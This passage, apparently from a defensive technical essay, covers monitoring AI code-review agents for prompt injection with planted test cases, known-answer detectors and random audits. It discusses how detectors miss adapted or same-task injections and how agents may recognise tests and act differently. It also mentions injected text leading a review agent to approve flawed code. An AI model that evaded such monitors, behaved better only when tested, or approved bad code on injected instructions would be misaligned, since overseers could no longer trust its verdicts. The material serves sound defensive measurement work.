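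Planted cases should also be left out of the counts of real verdicts. If an agent flags 30% of 400 real changes in a week and catches 90% of 15 planted flaws, including the planted cases would raise its flag rate to 32%. That increase is about one standard deviation of ordinary weekly variation, so a change in the number of planted cases could be mistaken for a change in the agent.

The defender has to replace cases periodically, because developers may train models on old public vulnerabilities, and a leaked case is no longer a fair test. The airport that Buser and colleagues studied replaced at least 10% of its images each year. Replacing the whole set at once would make the new detection rate impossible to compare with the old one. It is safer to replace a few cases at a time, after running each new one repeatedly on a trusted version of the agent.

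### Harmless planted cases

Planting only flawed cases lets a tester measure the detection rate but not the false alarm rate. Buser and colleagues had the same limitation because the airport's system did not record false alarms in a usable form. Another version of threat image projection shows screeners stored images of whole bags, some of them harmless, so it can measure both rates.

If the set includes harmless cases, a defender who sees the detection rate fall can check whether false alarms have fallen too. If they have, the agent's threshold for flagging cases has probably shifted, and its memory and instruction files are worth inspecting.

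Repaired versions of the planted flaws make useful harmless cases because the code is otherwise the same. But the poor discrimination between flawed and repaired code in the tests by Shahriar and colleagues suggests that repaired versions are unusually hard to recognise as safe, so the set should include ordinary changes too. Without harmless cases, every change from the test account would contain a flaw, and the agent could flag them all without reading the code.

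### Known-answer detection

Planted cases test an agent's judgement, whereas known-answer detection tests a piece of suspect text. The defender tells a model to repeat a random string that only the defender knows, and puts the suspect text after this instruction. If the model doesn't return the string, it has probably followed an instruction in the text. With the hidden markers used in peer review, the organisers instead look for signs that a model obeyed their hidden instruction.

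In *DataSentinel*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025) improved the method by training the detecting model to be more easily distracted by injected instructions. During training, they alternated between adapting the injected text to escape detection and adjusting the model to catch it. They tested the detector on seven language tasks, such as spam detection and summarisation, with 35,700 contaminated inputs. It raised almost no false alarms and missed at most 7% of injections of any existing kind. The untrained version raised false alarms on up to 10% of clean inputs and missed up to 21% of injections.

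DataSentinel did much worse when the injected task was the same kind as the agent's real task, which is the case most relevant to verdicts. Among injections adapted to the detector, it missed at most 6% when the two tasks differed, but 87% when both were sentiment analysis. Liu and colleagues explain that an attacker who only wants a different answer to the same question may not need an instruction. This applies to an attacker who wants a review agent to approve bad code, and cover stories like those in Canale's test contain no instruction to detect.

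Later tests found that DataSentinel could both miss injections and flag clean text. *PromptSleuth* (2025) reports that it missed up to 49% of injections on a broader benchmark but almost never flagged clean text. On long documents in *LongPIBench* (2026), it flagged 100% of clean inputs for paper review, 99% for résumé screening and 77% for email summaries. In the email task it caught 86% of the injections, so it barely distinguished injected inputs from clean ones (d' is about 0.34). In *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM*, Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025) identified a structural weakness in the whole approach, with detection as low as 1.5% for text written with the check in mind.

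Other detectors' false-alarm rates vary just as much with the input. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) found that both versions of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 detector had false-alarm rates near zero on two benchmarks for agents. In *LongPIBench*, Prompt Guard 2 flagged between 41% and 95% of clean inputs. A defender should therefore measure false alarms on the material their own agent reads, as *Passing the Test You Trained On* recommends.

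Known-answer detection is also a poor way to check for a persistent injection. An instruction file is supposed to contain instructions, so the detector may flag a legitimate file. Even a correct warning about a piece of text doesn't show whether the agent's verdicts have changed. Planted cases can show this even if no one knows where the injected text is.

### What planted cases miss

Like any separate test set, planted cases can't reveal injected text in one real submission. Finding that requires a paired re-run. Planted cases can also miss a persistent injection that applies only to one author's changes or one folder, because cases from other authors and folders will get normal verdicts.

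The chance of missing all three planted cases is also higher than 0.001 if the cases are similar. Suppose the agent catches 90% of SQL injection cases overall because it always misses one of ten coding styles and always catches the other nine. If the three planted cases share one style, the agent has a 10% chance of missing all three. Even a moderate correlation of 0.3 between misses would raise the chance to about 2% under a standard model of correlated outcomes.

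Running each case several times reduces this problem. If the agent, in a trusted state, caught each of the three cases in about nine of ten runs, that baseline already accounts for differences between the cases. If nothing had changed since then, the probability of missing all three in new, separate sessions would be close to 0.001. A model update could still cause all three misses, so the defender should run the same cases with trusted memory before blaming an injection.

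### Can the agent recognise a test?

An agent that recognises a planted case might judge it more carefully than real work. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models the records of 413 test sessions and 333 sessions of real use, including coding work, and asked which were tests. The models' AUROC scores were between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. AUROC is the chance that a model rates a random test session as more test-like than a random real one. In each company's family of closed models, the newest one scored highest, so later models may do better.

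These scores measure what a model can do when someone asks it directly. They don't show that an agent reviewing code would notice a planted change unprompted or alter its verdict. The models also saw whole sessions, which probably contain more clues than a single code change.

Evidence is mixed on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models' statements about being tested had little effect on what the models did. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. Some evaluators still take the risk seriously. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside organisation declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because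 its output so often included statements that it was being tested.

A defender can check how recognisable the planted cases are by mixing 50 of them with 50 real submissions and asking a separate model to label each one as planted or real. If it labels about half of the 100 correctly, the planted cases are probably hard to recognise. If it labels 70 correctly, they contain clues that need removing. Even if the separate model can't recognise the planted cases, the working agent might still recognise them, because its memory may contain something about the test account.

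When the data exist, a better check is to calculate how often the agent had flagged real vulnerabilities that customers, outside researchers or later investigations found. Airports get a similar check from covert tests. If the agent catches 90% of planted flaws but flagged only half of the real ones, the planted cases may be too easy or too recognisable. The real flaws may also be unusually hard, since easy ones are less likely to survive long enough for an outsider to find them.

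### Auditing a random sample of approvals

Planted cases cover only the flaws the defender thought of. A person who reads a random sample of the agent's approvals can find any kind of mistake, including one caused by text in a single submission, but this takes far more work. If 1 in 200 approvals is wrong, it takes about 600 random audits to have a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake, since the chance of finding none is 0.995⁶⁰⁰, or about 5%. A team that audits a tenth of the 280 weekly approvals in the previous section's example would need about 21 weeks.

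One wrong approval isn't evidence of an attack, because an unaffected agent also makes mistakes. The team would need about 1,600 audits to detect that the error rate had doubled from 1 in 200 to 1 in 100, using the error limits in the table above.

Planted cases can reveal class suppression with less work than a random audit. If the agent in that example stopped reporting SQL injection, its 284 weekly approvals would include about four such flaws. An auditor would have to read about 210 random approvals to have a 95% chance of finding one of them. A defender running the three planted cases would see the agent miss all of them on the first run.

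The figure of 600 also assumes that auditors never miss a flaw. Auditors looking for one bad approval in 200 have the same problem as airport screeners, because almost everything they read is fine. If they missed 30% of the flaws, as the people in Wolfe's experiment did when targets were rare, the team would need about 850 audits. The defender can measure this miss rate by adding planted cases to the auditors' sample too.
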